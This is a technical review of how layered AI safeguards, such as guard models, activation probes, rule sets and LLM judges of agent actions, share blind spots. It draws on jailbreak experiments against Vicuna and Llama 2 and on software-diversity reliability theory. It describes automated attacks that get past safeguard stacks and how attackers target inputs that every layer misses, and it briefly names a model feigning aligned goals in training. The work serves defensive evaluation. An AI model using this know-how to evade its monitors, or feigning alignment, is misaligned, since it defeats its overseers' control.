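In Yang's experiment, GPT-5.5 let through 8 of the 560 actions that a safeguard ought to block, and Claude Haiku 4.5 let through 59. If their misses were independent, the two models would be expected to share fewer than one. They shared 6, so Haiku missed three-quarters of the actions that GPT-5.5 missed. Yet the correlation coefficient φ is only 0.25, because it cannot exceed 0.35 when the two miss rates differ this much.

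Yang therefore also converts joint miss rates into a number of multiplication-equivalent layers. This is the number of independent safeguards, each with the stack's typical miss rate, that would together miss as much as the real stack does. The typical rate g is the geometric mean of the members' miss rates, which for two safeguards is √(p₁p₂). The number of equivalent layers is

n = ln(joint miss rate) / ln(g).

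Two safeguards count as 2 layers if their misses are independent, and as 1 if they have equal miss rates and always miss the same inputs. If the rates are unequal, the minimum is ln(p₁)/ln(g), which is above 1 because even a completely redundant pair is as good as its better member. GPT-5.5 and Haiku come to 1.40 layers against a minimum of 1.31, so their misses overlap almost completely. The layer count measures overlap, not quality, so two independent safeguards that each miss half of all inputs also count as 2 layers.

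### Seven safeguards around two open models

Alotaibi and Ahmed used Vicuna 7B, a model with weak safety training, and Llama 2 7B Chat, which refuses harmful requests much more readily. Both date from 2023. Five of the safeguards are checkers:

- a likelihood filter, which blocks improbable text;
- a token-anomaly filter, which looks for unusual combinations of characters and words;
- two activation probes, which are simple classifiers that read the generator's internal activations, one at an early layer of the network and one at a middle layer;
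- a guard model, which is a separate language model that classifies content as safe or unsafe.

The other two safeguards change what the generator does. A priming prompt encourages it to refuse, and an aggregator gives it several altered copies of the user's prompt and returns one of the majority answers.

Alotaibi and Ahmed took 100 harmful requests from a public benchmark and ran an automated attack three times against each safeguard and against the model with no safeguard. Another language model graded the answers. An attempt counts as a breach if the system returns a harmful answer.

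They distinguish three measurements of how well safeguards combine:

- **Same request.** Attack each safeguard separately and count the requests that get past both. The attacker may need a different prompt for each safeguard, so a joint breach does not mean that any one prompt defeats both.
- **Same prompt.** Give every safeguard identical prompts and count the prompts that get past both. The formula for p₁₂ applies to this measurement, because all the safeguards in a deployed stack face the same conversation.
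- **Whole stack.** Attack the safeguards while they work together.

### The same request with and without safeguards

The attack succeeded on 74 per cent of attempts against Vicuna without safeguards. The guard model reduced this to 3 per cent and the aggregator to 65 per cent. The other five safeguards made no detectable difference.

For the fifteen pairs of safeguards that did not include the guard model, φ ranged from 0.488 to 0.646 and averaged 0.585. When Alotaibi and Ahmed compared separate runs of the attack on the bare model, the three comparisons ranged from 0.564 to 0.658 and averaged 0.620. Five of the fifteen pairs were above this average, the highest by 0.026, and ten were below it. The experiment therefore can't distinguish any of these pairs from no safeguards at all, and their φ values don't by themselves show that the safeguards share large blind spots.

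The Eckhardt–Lee formula explains how two runs with no safeguard can be so strongly correlated. If h(x) is the probability that the attack obtains a harmful answer to request x, two independent runs both succeed on x with probability h(x)², so φ measures how unevenly h varies between requests. With an average h of 0.74, a φ of 0.620 implies a variance of about 0.12. The maximum would be 0.19, if the attack always succeeded on some requests and never on the others.

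Alotaibi and Ahmed estimated the effect of difficulty in two ways. When they controlled for how often the attack on the bare model succeeded on each request, the average φ of the fifteen pairs fell from 0.585 to 0.171, a reduction of 71 per cent. Their random-intercept model, which assumed that difficulty was the only link between safeguards, predicted a φ of 0.487, 83 per cent of the observed value.

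The remaining 0.171 is not good evidence of a shared cause, because three runs per request measure difficulty only roughly. Two more runs of the attack on the bare model would have only difficulty in common. If every pair of runs has a correlation of 0.620, the standard formula for partial correlation would still give about 0.22 for those two runs after the same control, which is more than the safeguards' 0.171.

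On Llama 2, the same control reduced the average φ by only 34 per cent, from 0.285 to 0.187. Alotaibi and Ahmed conclude that the share explained by difficulty depends on the model under attack. Part of the difference probably comes from measurement. The attack succeeded on only about 15 of the 100 requests to the bare Llama 2, and the φ values between its runs were 0.504, 0.237 and 0.171, an average of 0.304. If two more runs on the bare model correlated with each other and with the earlier runs at that average, controlling for difficulty would still leave a partial correlation of about 0.16. The control would then remove only about half of a correlation produced entirely by difficulty.

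Alotaibi and Ahmed repeated the Vicuna experiment with a different kind of attack. Agreement between runs on the bare model was 0.296, and the highest agreement between any pair of safeguards was only 0.030 above this, so again no pair stood out. But the guard model let through 19 per cent of these attempts, compared with 3 per cent before, although the new attack tried about a thirtieth as many prompts. Alotaibi and Ahmed therefore argue that a diversity figure applies to a particular combination of stack, attacker and generator. The older theory of coincident failures assumes a fixed usage distribution, but an attacker chooses the inputs and can concentrate on those that the safeguards handle badly.

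The grading added some noise, as two calls to the grader on the same answer disagreed about whether a breach had occurred 4.7 per cent of the time. One of the two researchers labelled 618 answers by hand, most chosen because the grader had been inconsistent or had given no verdict. The researcher agreed with the grader on 79 per cent of a small sample of answers on which its five verdicts had been unanimous, and no more often than chance on those where they had split. Replacing the grader's labels with the human ones lowered the φ between runs on the bare model to 0.594, and no pair without the guard model had a higher φ.

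### The generator's part in every breach

A breach requires the generator to produce a harmful answer and the checker to miss it. If the two fail independently on a given request, then in the earlier notation the probability of a breach is h(x)m₁(x) with one checker and h(x)m₂(x) with another. Both probabilities include h(x), so breaches are correlated even if the checkers' own errors are unrelated.

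For example, suppose that the generator always gives a harmful answer to 74 per cent of requests and never to the rest. Two checkers each miss a proportion m of the harmful answers, at random and independently of each other. The correlation between their breaches is

φ = m(1 − h) / (1 − hm), with h = 0.74.

| Checker's miss rate on harmful answers | Breach rate behind one checker | φ between the two checkers' breaches |
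|---|---|---|
| 5% | 3.7% | 0.01 |
| 50% | 37% | 0.21 |
| 95% | 70% | 0.83 |
| 100% | 74% | 1 |

The checkers never influence each other and have no blind spots in common, but φ rises from almost 0 to 1 as they get worse. High φ among weak safeguards is therefore expected even without a shared cause, and low φ among strong safeguards is equally weak evidence of independence. The six pairs that included the guard model had φ between 0.014 and 0.110. The guard model and the likelihood filter had breach rates of 3 and 72 per cent respectively, which limit their φ to about 0.11, and they reached that limit. Nearly every request that got past the guard model must therefore also have got past the filter.

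Alotaibi and Ahmed found that most of the safeguards added little protection. They gave each one the same 800 prompts, taken from the separate attacks on Vicuna, and compared its breaches with those of the model without safeguards.

| Safeguard | Breach rate in separate attacks | Prompts blocked, out of 800 | φ with the bare model on the 800 prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Likelihood filter | 0.72 | 0 | 1.000 |
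| Early-layer probe | 0.75 | 0 | 1.000 |
| Token-anomaly filter | 0.74 | 7 | 0.981 |
| Middle-layer probe | 0.73 | 30 | 0.942 |
| Priming prompt | 0.75 | 0 | 0.645 |
| Aggregator | 0.65 | 0 | 0.440 |
| Guard model | 0.03 | 786 | 0.071 |

The φ between the likelihood filter and the early-layer probe was 1 because neither blocked anything. In the eighteen pairs where at most one safeguard changed the generator's answer, φ was within 0.04 of the lower of the two safeguards' correlations with the bare model. Without comparing the safeguards with the bare model, a researcher could have mistaken two inactive safeguards for two that shared a blind spot.

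On Llama 2, the middle-layer probe blocked 514 of the 800 prompts, an average miss rate of about 36 per cent, but its φ with the bare model was still 0.965. If the probe only blocks prompts and otherwise leaves answers alone, that φ implies that it missed at least 93 per cent of the prompts that produced harmful answers from the bare model. Nearly all the prompts it blocked were ones that Llama 2 would have refused anyway. The token-anomaly filter blocked only 295 prompts, but its φ with the bare model was 0.520, so it stopped far more of the prompts that would have succeeded.

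Testing whether two checkers share a blind spot requires looking only at the generator's harmful answers and comparing which ones each checker misses. On Vicuna, four of the checkers missed almost all of these answers and the guard model missed almost none, so there was hardly any variation to correlate. Alotaibi and Ahmed acknowledge that their analysis works only where defences sometimes fail, and that measuring correlation among effective safeguards is an open problem.

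They had expected a shared cause, because every safeguard protected the same generator, but their results can be explained without one. They suggest testing for a shared cause by strengthening the generator's safety training while leaving the safeguards unchanged. If the generator is responsible for the remaining correlation, the correlation should fall.

### The assembled stack

Attacking each safeguard separately also gives a prediction of how often attacks will get past the whole stack: the proportion of requests that got past every safeguard. Alotaibi and Ahmed compared this prediction with the results of attacks on the assembled stack around Vicuna.

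| Stack | Predicted breach rate | Measured breach rate | Best member alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Likelihood filter and token-anomaly filter | 0.65 | 0.72 | 0.72 |
| Two activation probes | 0.67 | 0.75 | 0.73 |
| Middle-layer probe and priming prompt | 0.67 | 0.76 | 0.73 |
| Token-anomaly filter and aggregator | 0.59 | 0.66 | 0.65 |
| Six safeguards, without the guard model | 0.47 | 0.57 | 0.65 |
| All seven safeguards | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.03 |

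No pair did better than its stronger member. The six-layer stack let through 57.3% of attempts, compared with 64.7% for its best member and a predicted 47.3%, so it achieved less than half of the predicted improvement. Multiplying the six breach rates, which assumes that the layers fail independently, would have given about 14%. A test of 300 attempts detected no improvement from the seven-layer stack over the guard model alone.

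Alotaibi and Ahmed attribute the gap between prediction and measurement to interactions between safeguards, which separate measurements cannot capture. For the pairs, chance is a sufficient explanation. An attack on the bare model succeeds 74 per cent of the time, and separate runs have a φ of 0.620, so two runs both succeed on

0.74² + 0.620 × 0.74 × 0.26 = 0.67

of the requests. A "stack" of two imaginary safeguards that do nothing would therefore have a predicted breach rate of 0.67 and a real one of 0.74. The figures for the first three pairs in the table are almost the same. The prediction counts a request as safe if either of two separate attacks happened to fail, but a deployed pair faces one attack, and bad luck on a different occasion does not protect it.

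The six-layer stack gave the opposite result in the first version of the preprint, from August 2026. The predicted breach rate was 0.190 and the measured rate was 0, because the attack found no prompt that got past all six safeguards at once. The November revision repeated every attack three times and corrected a flaw that had made attacks on different safeguards follow the same random sequence. In both versions, measuring the safeguards separately did not predict the stack's breach rate, but the errors were in opposite directions. A measured breach rate is therefore only a lower limit on what a more thorough attacker could achieve.

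The stack's false alarms were also hard to predict. On 100 harmless prompts, each of the seven safeguards alone led to refusals of between 8 and 39 per cent. If these refusals had been independent, at least one safeguard would have refused 81 per cent of the prompts. The actual figure was 60 per cent, because many of the refusals overlapped. But the full stack refused 83 per cent, including 23 prompts that no safeguard had refused alone. The priming prompt and the aggregator change what the generator receives, and together they caused refusals that neither caused separately. The usual argument that overlap reduces a stack's false alarms holds only if the checkers do not alter one another's inputs.

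### Rules and model judges for an agent's actions

An AI agent acts by calling tools, for instance to delete a file or change a cloud server's settings. Yang tested five safeguards that judge each proposed action before it takes effect. One is a set of 174 rules that match patterns in the text of the action. The other four are language models: GPT-5.5, Claude Haiku 4.5, Claude Sonnet 5 and Claude Opus 5. Yang recorded the model's name with every call and found that Claude Opus 4.8 had answered 50 of the 112 batches of requests sent to Opus 5.

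The test contained 1,119 actions, 560 of them labeled "block". The actions were written as test cases, so a safeguard could fail without a generator first complying. This removes the factor h(x) that linked the breaches in the Vicuna experiment, so the test compares only the safeguards' own errors. No attacker adapted to the safeguards.

| Pair | Miss rates | Joint misses expected under independence | Joint misses observed | Equivalent layers |
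|---|---|---|---|---|
| Haiku and Opus | 10.5%, 10.5% | 6 | 29 | 1.32 |
| Sonnet and Opus | 17.0%, 10.5% | 10 | 49 | 1.21 |
| GPT-5.5 and Haiku | 1.4%, 10.5% | 1 | 6 | 1.40 |
| Rules and Haiku | 13.4%, 10.5% | 8 | 9 | 1.94 |
| Rules and Opus | 13.4%, 10.5% | 8 | 7 | 2.06 |
| Rules and Sonnet | 13.4%, 17.0% | 13 | 10 | 2.13 |

Haiku and Opus each missed 10.5 per cent of the actions. If their misses had been independent, 1.1 per cent of the actions would have got past both, but 5.2 per cent did. For the rules and Opus, 1.3 per cent got past both, close to the 1.4 per cent expected from independent misses. The median φ was 0.342 for the six pairs of judges and 0.002 for the four pairs that combined the rules with a judge.

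These figures count a verdict of "review", which sends the action to a person, as a success. GPT-5.5 gave that verdict on 47 of the 560 actions. If nobody is available to review those actions, they count as misses, and GPT-5.5's miss rate rises from 1.4 to 9.8 per cent. Its φ with the other judges, which had ranged from 0.146 to 0.253, rises to at least 0.328. The median φ for all pairs of judges rises to 0.430, while the median for pairs that include the rules stays near zero, at 0.014. GPT-5.5 had seemed more accurate and more independent than the other judges largely because it passed hard cases to a person.

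Using a judge from another company did not solve the problem. Yang also tested DeepSeek V4 Flash on 431 of the actions, and its φ was between 0.27 and 0.44 with the other judges and 0.06 with the rules. Kim and colleagues similarly found that models from different companies often make the same mistakes.

Yang does not claim that rules and judges fail independently. A low φ may only mean that the test was too small to detect a connection, so Yang treated odds ratios from one-half to two as close enough to independence. The experiment could not show that any of the four pairs fell within that range. For the rules and GPT-5.5, which shared only two misses, the 90 per cent interval for the odds ratio ran from 0.31 to 10.02.

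The apparent independence also depends on the inputs. The rules missed 6.2 per cent of the dangerous actions in the collection their developers used to tune them, and 6.1 per cent in a second collection, which prompted some additional rules. In a third collection, about cloud services and other unfamiliar subjects, they missed 46 of 87 (52.9 per cent). A safeguard that misses half of the dangerous actions stops only about half of what its partner misses, even if the two fail independently.

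On 558 risky code snippets collected by a separate team, the rules missed 431 and the three Claude judges each missed between 336 and 407. The misses of the rules and a judge were only about halfway between complete overlap and independence, and those of two judges were much closer to complete overlap. The near-zero correlations in the main test may therefore be partly due to how well the rules fitted the actions in that test.

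A safeguard's accuracy on its own was a poor guide to how much it added to a stack. Extra rules for cloud services reduced the rules' overall miss rate from 13.9 to 11.1 per cent, counting reviews as misses. But they caught no action that a stack of three judges had missed, because the judges had already caught every relevant case. A crude list of 50 forbidden patterns missed 85.7 per cent of the dangerous actions, yet caught a few that three judges had all missed. Yang counted the catches each safeguard added to three judges, totalled over the four possible groups of three. The original rules added 86 and a fourth judge added 22. If reviews count as successes, the totals are much closer, at 31 and 21.

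The correlations were more stable than the miss rates. When Yang repeated the test with fixed model versions, Claude Sonnet 4.6 missed 21 dangerous actions, compared with 95 for Sonnet 5 in the main test. Pairs of judges still provided 1.20 to 1.37 equivalent layers, and the rules with a judge provided 1.88 to 2.18, counting reviews as misses. However, all the judges received the same style of instructions, and the three main collections came from the project that produced the rules. Repeating the test or changing the model versions does not remove these two shared influences.

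### Difficulty among the judges

To estimate how much of the judges' dependence came from difficulty, Yang scored each action's difficulty as the proportion of safeguards outside the pair that missed it. When only the other two judges were used for scoring, difficulty accounted for 53.9 per cent of the excess joint misses. Adding the rules reduced the share to 31.8 per cent. If reviews count as misses, the two figures are 61.8 and 48.1 per cent.

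Adding the rules to the probe set lowers difficulty's share because the rules and the judges miss different actions, so the rules' misses are a poor guide to which actions judges find hard. The other two judges are also imperfect probes. They can sort actions into only three levels of difficulty, which makes difficulty's share look too small. But three of the four judges are Anthropic models, and any gaps in their shared training make it look too large. Yang concludes that the data cannot determine the share.

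Yang also marked the actions whose text disguised a command, to test whether disguise caused judges to fail together. Two judges failed together less often on disguised commands than on other commands, so disguise does not explain their shared misses. But two judges failed together on only a few disguised commands, which limits how much the test could rule out.

Yang's main comparison is an earlier study of seven safeguards, the August version of Alotaibi and Ahmed's preprint *Layered LLM Defenses as an Ensemble*, which also supplied the method of scoring difficulty. It reported φ between 0.30 and 0.75 for fifteen pairs, and Yang notes that the judges' correlations are of similar size. This similarity is weak evidence of a common explanation, because how readily the generator answers can produce such values by itself in the Vicuna experiment, whereas the test of agent actions has no generator.

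For the same reason, the 71 per cent that difficulty explained on Vicuna cannot be compared with the 31.8 to 61.8 per cent among the judges. The Vicuna figure concerns which requests made the generator comply, while the judges' range concerns which actions were hard to recognise as dangerous. In the formula for a generator and its checker, Alotaibi and Ahmed mostly measured variation in h(x), and Yang measured the covariance between the m(x) of different checkers. Only the comparisons with the bare model on identical prompts directly show the covariance between h and m, which determines how much harm gets past a single checker. The clearest case in either preprint is the Llama 2 probe that stopped mainly the prompts that would have failed anyway.

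### Activation probes beside separate classifiers

Developers have begun to combine activation probes with separate classifiers, partly because a probe reuses activations that the generator has already computed and so adds almost no computation. In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) compared a probe on Claude Sonnet 4 with two separate language models that Anthropic had fine-tuned as classifiers, one about three times the size of the other. The comparison used about 7,000 exchanges in which people had tried to obtain information about chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons.

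The probe's scores had a lower rank correlation with the larger classifier's scores than the smaller classifier's scores did. Averaging the scores of the probe and the larger classifier let through fewer harmful exchanges than using either alone or combining the two classifiers. The probe had learned from the same kind of examples as the classifiers, with labels from another Anthropic classifier. Reading a different signal therefore helped despite the similar training data, as it did for the programmers' self-checks that could examine a program's internal state.

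A rank correlation compares how two checkers order all the exchanges, from least to most suspicious. It can be low even if both checkers miss the same difficult exchanges, because they may disagree about the harmless or obviously dangerous ones. The improvement from averaging is more direct evidence that their misses differ. Cunningham and colleagues chose the weights for each combination using the same exchanges they tested it on, which favours the combinations. However, they found that equal weights did nearly as well for the probe and the larger classifier.

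The system built for deployment gets only part of this benefit. The probe reads every exchange and passes about 5.5 per cent of traffic to the classifier, and the system then combines the two scores. If the probe gives a harmful exchange a low score, the classifier never reads it, so the difference between their errors can help only with exchanges that the probe already scores as somewhat suspicious.

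*Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini (2026)* describes a similar arrangement for Google's models. The probe decides cases where its score is very high or very low and leaves the rest, about 8 per cent, to the language model Gemini 2.5 Flash. The combination had a lower error rate than either alone, though with wide error bars. If that gain is real, the cases each one decides must include some that it gets right and the other would get wrong.

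## What a developer may claim for a stack

If the layers of a stack do not interfere, a developer can claim that the stack does no worse than its best layer, however their failures overlap. In the three-class example of a generator and its checker, that limit is 7,700 harmful answers per million requests, although only 2,099 get through. Any claim of a rate below the best layer's needs further argument or evidence.

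### The common-cause bound

Suppose that some event can disable every layer at once, such as a configuration error that switches off screening for one product. Let γ be an upper limit on the probability of that event, and let ε₁ to εₙ be upper limits on the layers' miss rates when it has not happened. If the layers then miss independently,

P(all layers miss) ≤ γ + (1 − γ) × ε₁ε₂⋯εₙ.

*SAGE* (Eslamimehr, 2026), a preprint that proposes an architecture for safeguards around generative AI, proves this in one line. If the event happens, at worst every layer misses, and if it doesn't, the miss rates multiply. The following figures assume that each layer misses 5 per cent of harmful requests and that γ is 1 in 1,000.

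| Layers | Joint misses per million if independent | Common-cause bound per million |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2,500 | 3,498 |
| 3 | 125 | 1,125 |
| 4 | 6 | 1,006 |
| 5 | 0.3 | 1,000 |

The fourth and fifth layers barely lower the bound, because no number of layers can bring it below γ. A developer who wants to claim a joint miss rate of 1 in 10,000 must show that γ is no higher than that. Eslamimehr treats this limit as the formal argument for using different vendors, training data and kinds of signal, since only these can reduce γ.

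Studies of redundant hardware, which according to City St George's, University of London, came before those of redundant software, use a related quantity called the beta factor. β is the share of a component's failures that come from causes affecting its partner too. If each of two components fails with probability p, both fail with probability

βp + ((1 − β)p)².

With p = 0.01 and β = 0.1, the probability that both components fail is 0.00108, about eleven times the rate under independence. Adding a second component can reduce failures by a factor of at most 1/β, which is ten here, however reliable both become. When a developer improves the components, γ stays the same, whereas the common-cause rate βp falls with p if β is constant. For two of the Claude models that Yang tested as judges of an agent's actions, β would be a little under one-half.

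Hardware engineers can estimate β from records of many similar components. A stack's β is harder to carry over from one setting to another, because it includes the effect of input difficulty and so changes with how common hard inputs are.

Difficulty is also a problem for the common-cause bound, which assumes that layers fail independently whenever the disabling event is absent. Most hard inputs only make a layer more likely to fail, without disabling it. If the developer in the three-class example counts every hard request as a disabling event, γ is 0.01 and the bound is 10,037 harmful answers per million, more than the generator produces without any checker. If the developer leaves hard requests out of γ, the remaining misses are not independent and the bound is invalid. A sharper version would use the joint failure rate on hard requests, 0.5 × 0.4, instead of assuming that every layer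 misses. That gives 2,037 per million, close to the true 2,099 but still too low, because easy and moderate requests also differ in difficulty.

The formula is therefore more useful as a warning than as a way of calculating a failure rate. It shows how little extra layers achieve when a shared cause exists, but a developer still has to find γ. Eslamimehr suggests estimating γ from exercises in which testers attack the system or change its inputs, but an event rare enough to be tolerable will seldom appear in them.

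### Testing the assembled stack

Testing the whole stack counts joint misses directly, so the developer does not need to know why layers fail together. If the joint miss rate is q, the probability of seeing no joint misses in n independent cases is (1 − q)ⁿ. Setting this equal to 0.05 gives q ≈ 3/n, so a developer who sees none can claim with 95 per cent confidence that the joint miss rate is at most about 3/n. This limit is 1 per cent for 300 cases and 1 in 10,000 for 30,000 cases. One joint miss raises it to about 4.7/n.

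According to the review of software diversity by Littlewood and colleagues, a protection system needs about 4,600 failure-free demands to support a failure rate of 1 in 1,000 with 99 per cent confidence, and 46,000 to support 1 in 10,000. Engineers completed such a test for the software-based protection system at Sizewell B, and the British regulator eventually accepted a rate of 1 in 1,000 for it.

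A developer can run 46,000 requests through a stack in far less time than engineers can simulate 46,000 reactor emergencies, but the claim a test supports depends on which requests it uses. If 1 request in 1,000 is harmful, a test on 30,000 ordinary requests with no failures supports a claim that no more than 1 request in 10,000 is a harmful one that succeeds. That would still allow one harmful request in ten to succeed. To claim that no more than 1 in 10,000 harmful requests succeeds, the developer needs 30,000 harmful cases, or 30 million ordinary requests, again with no failures. Slight rewordings of a few hundred prompts do not count as 30,000 independent cases.

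A grader also has to decide whether each answer was harmful. For a stack, the grader is often another language model, which may overlook the same harmful answers as the checker. If it recognises only half of the joint misses, a test with no recorded failures supports an upper bound of 6/n instead of 3/n, and the developer cannot tell this from the test results.

The conservative approach in Littlewood and colleagues' review is to treat a repaired program as new and count only the failure-free cases since the last repair, because the repair may have introduced a fault. By the same reasoning, a developer who retrains the generator or a checker has to start counting again.

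### A checker that might never miss

The British nuclear industry had reason to look for another argument, because nobody thought it plausible to claim that Sizewell B's software-based protection system, with about 100,000 lines of code, was free of faults. The reactor also has a much simpler hard-wired protection system, and either system can shut it down. Littlewood and Rushby (2012), in *Reasoning About The Reliability Of Diverse Two-Channel Systems*, worked out what an assessor could claim for such a pair if the simpler system might be perfect, meaning that it would never fail in a way that matters for safety.

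Let pA be the probability that the complex channel A fails on a randomly chosen input, and pB the probability that the simple channel B is imperfect. A perfect B cannot fail. Littlewood and Rushby assume the worst about an imperfect one, which is that it fails whenever A does. Then

P(both fail) ≤ P(A fails and B is imperfect)
= P(A fails | B is imperfect) × P(B is imperfect)
= pA × pB.

The last step concerns whether B is imperfect, so it differs from the independence assumption that the Knight–Leveson experiment refuted, which concerned failures on the same input. If B fails on an input, that is evidence that the input is hard, which makes A more likely to fail on it too. But imperfection is a property of the whole channel, so if pA is known, learning that B has a fault somewhere doesn't change the probability that A will fail on the next input.

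Assessors do not know pA and pB exactly, and their doubts about the two may be connected. If A fails in testing, for example, they may suspect that the developers misunderstood the requirements for both channels. Littlewood and Rushby put all such doubts into a separate probability C that both channels are certain to fail. The upper bound on the pair's failure probability is then C + (1 − C) × PA × PB, where PA and PB are the assessors' estimates. This has the same form as the common-cause bound. With C = 10⁻⁵, PA = 10⁻³ and PB = 10⁻², the pair fails on at most about 2 in 100,000 demands. British assessors commonly reject any claim that a whole system's failure probability is below about 10⁻⁴ or 10⁻⁵, so in effect they never treat C as negligible.

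An Airbus A340 emergency in 2005 shows the kind of mistake that belongs in C. Two of the aircraft's engines stopped over Europe because their tanks were empty, although other tanks held plenty of fuel. Two computers controlled the pumps that moved fuel between tanks, and the system let the healthier one issue commands. A fault kept that computer's commands from reaching the pumps. A separate device monitored fuel levels, but the warning computer blocked its alarm unless both control computers had failed. The alarm had no effect because the designers had misjudged when a control computer counted as healthy. A stack has a similar weakness if a rule about when to consult a checker is based on a false assumption.

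Before calling a checker possibly perfect, Littlewood and Rushby would want evidence that includes a formal specification that captures the critical properties, a proof that the program meets it, and tests without failures. A single failure in the final testing invalidates the claim, and the developer has to replace the checker.

A trained safety classifier cannot meet this standard. Nobody has a formal specification of harmful text, and developers know that their classifiers miss some of it. For these classifiers pB is 1, so the bound becomes pA, the generator's failure rate.

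A narrow rule, such as "The agent may not delete files outside its working folder", is a better candidate because a programmer can state it exactly and might be able to prove that it holds. Eslamimehr's architecture has a similar rule that no classifier or monitor can disclose information about a user to outsiders without valid authorisation and a person's approval. Eslamimehr checked a simplified model of the architecture with the PRISM model checker. Littlewood and Rushby would also want evidence about the running code.

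The bound covers only the harm that the rule defines. Suppose an agent takes a dangerous action in 1 task out of 1,000, 30 per cent of those actions are deletions covered by the rule, and the rule is imperfect with probability 0.01. At most 3 covered deletions per million tasks get through, along with 700 dangerous actions of other kinds, so the rule reduces the total by about 30 per cent. A rule that blocks everything would have no misses, so Littlewood and Rushby account for unnecessary shutdowns separately.

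Zhao, Littlewood and colleagues, in *Modeling the probability of failure on demand (pfd) of a 1-out-of-2 system*, extend the argument to a channel that is only "quasi-perfect". If that means a failure rate of at most a tiny ε, the same steps give a bound of pA × pB + ε, where pB is the probability that the channel does not meet this standard. A classifier might meet it in principle, but showing by testing alone that its failure rate is below ε takes about 3/ε test cases without a failure, and a developer with that evidence would hardly need the product pA × pB.

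### Inputs chosen by an attacker

The arguments so far assume that inputs are drawn from a usage distribution, but an attacker chooses them. In *Redundancy and Diversity in Security*, Littlewood and Strigini (2004) considered whether the theory of software diversity still applies in that case, using the example of a pair of intrusion detectors, programs that watch a network for attacks.

They defend the use of probability on the grounds that, although an attacker acts deliberately, the defender does not know which attack will come next and can describe that uncertainty with a distribution over attacks. The Littlewood–Miller formula then holds for two detectors, with each attack x as an input. But they note that attackers control the mix of attacks and may intensively exploit any hole they find until somebody closes it. An average over past attacks is therefore a poor guide to what happens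 after the first success.

In the three-class example, the stack releases harmful output on about 0.2 per cent of requests in ordinary use. An attacker who learned to send only hard requests would succeed on 0.5 × 0.4, or 20 per cent, of them. In ten independent attempts, the attacker would have an 89 per cent chance of succeeding at least once. Against a persistent attacker, the largest value of h(x)m(x) on any input matters more than its average.

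Ranking stacks by failure rate in ordinary use can give the opposite order from ranking them by resistance to attack. Suppose one stack fails on every input with probability 1 in 1,000, while another always fails on 1 input in 100,000 and never on the rest. The second is a hundred times safer in ordinary use but useless against an attacker who finds the inputs it always fails on. An input that is hard for every layer may do no harm for years because nobody sends it, but an attacker has good reason to look for it.

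Each of the developer's arguments changes when someone is attacking the stack. If an attacker can cause the disabling event, γ is no longer a frequency. A test of n requests with no breach supports a bound of 3/n only for attacks like those in the test. No breach in 100 requests would support a bound of about 3 per cent, but an attack that at first never got past six safeguards succeeded on 57 per cent of attempts after Alotaibi and Ahmed corrected and repeated it. The argument from a possibly perfect checker is weakened least, because no input can defeat a sound rule. If the attacker can always make the generator fail, pA rises to 1 and the bound becomes pB, the probability that the rule has a flaw.

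Littlewood and Strigini offer another claim that needs no independence. For each type of attack, the pair misses no more than its better member does. Averaging these limits over types gives

P(both miss) ≤ Σ P(type i) × min(QA|i, QB|i),

where QA|i is the rate at which detector A misses attacks of type i. Suppose A misses 1 per cent of the first type and 30 per cent of the second, while B misses 20 and 2 per cent. If the types are equally common, A misses 15.5 per cent overall and B misses 11 per cent, so the overall rates support a claim of 11 per cent for the pair. The rates for each type support 1.5 per cent. Even if attackers switch entirely to the second type, the limit is only 2 per cent.

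This is a good reason to publish a checker's miss rates by category. Littlewood and Strigini found that testers of intrusion detectors seldom did so. Even with those rates, the limit can fail if attackers find cases within a category that are harder than the tested ones.

### A second layer or a better checker

Money spent on a second layer could instead improve the first. Hatton argued in *N-version Design vs. One Good Version* (1997) that three ordinary versions with a majority vote would be more reliable than a single state-of-the-art version costing the same, even though the three versions' failures are dependent. He also expected the advantage to grow as reliability requirements became stricter.

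Littlewood, Popov and Strigini (2000), in *N-version design Versus one Good Version*, replied that this depends on how much voting reduces the failure rate as the versions improve. They measured the reduction by dividing the average failure rate of single versions by that of groups of three. For all 27 Knight–Leveson programs the ratio was 19. They then removed the worst programs to imitate a better development process, which first reduced the ratio to 7 and later raised it as high as 92. This roughly fits Hatton's expectation. In a second experiment, they ran 20 versions under six sets of conditions, some of which simulated failed sensors.

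| Average failure rate of a single version | Gain from a vote of three |
|---|---|
| 0.000038 | 2.1 |
| 0.000073 | 4.3 |
| 0.000083 | 4.9 |
| 0.000472 | 3.4 |
| 0.006387 | 63.9 |
| 0.028928 | 12.1 |

Here the gain was generally smaller when the versions were more reliable. Littlewood, Popov and Strigini acknowledge that neither experiment was designed to answer the question. They conclude that dependence can increase or decrease as versions improve, so nobody can say in advance that diversity will always be the better investment.

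Others prefer a single good version. The blog post *N-Version Programming... For the nth Time* (2009) accepts that redundant versions improve reliability, but argues that the gain is too small to justify the cost compared with other kinds of fault tolerance. It cites Lui Sha, who in 2001 compared spending a fixed budget on one reliable implementation with splitting it across three that vote, and almost always favoured the single implementation. Littlewood and colleagues' review reports that Airbus used diverse software, while Boeing decided against it for the 777 because keeping teams apart would have restricted communication between software and system engineers. That communication is an important protection against mistakes in the requirements.

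If a second checker would miss a share s of the harmful answers that the first misses, and a better replacement for the first would miss a share r of them, then adding the second checker is more effective when s is smaller than r. Yang's test of judges for an agent's actions allows a rough comparison. Claude Haiku 4.5 alone missed 59 dangerous actions. Adding Claude Opus 5 reduced the misses to 29, and adding a set of rules reduced them to 9. Replacing Haiku with GPT-5.5 left 8, assuming people caught every dangerous action it referred to them. The rules, a cheap layer of a different kind, did almost as well as a much better judge and far better than a second judge of the same kind. A second checker also adds false alarms, which a better single checker need not do.

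### Failure modes that training methods share

The generator's own refusals are usually the first layer, and developers may train them by several methods at once. Dung and Mai compared seven methods of making AI systems safe with seven failure modes to see whether the methods would fail under the same conditions. In one failure mode, a model pretends to share its developers' goals during training. In another, judging an answer is no easier than producing it.

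Three of the methods differ mainly in who supplies the feedback. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people rate the model's answers. In a variant, another model rates them. In weak-to-strong generalisation, a weaker supervisor trains a more capable model. Dung and Mai judge the last two vulnerable to the same six failure modes, and human feedback to five of those six. They attribute this overlap to a common pipeline, in which developers train a model on large amounts of text and then adjust it. These three methods are also the cheapest to adopt.

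Other combinations, such as debate with representation engineering, look better in Dung and Mai's analysis. In debate, two models argue opposite sides before a human judge. In representation engineering, developers find and alter the internal activations that correspond to concepts such as honesty. The only failure mode that clearly defeats both is that good behaviour in training may not carry over to new situations. They conclude that researchers should often choose a less reliable method that fails in different ways from existing methods over a more reliable one that shares their failures.

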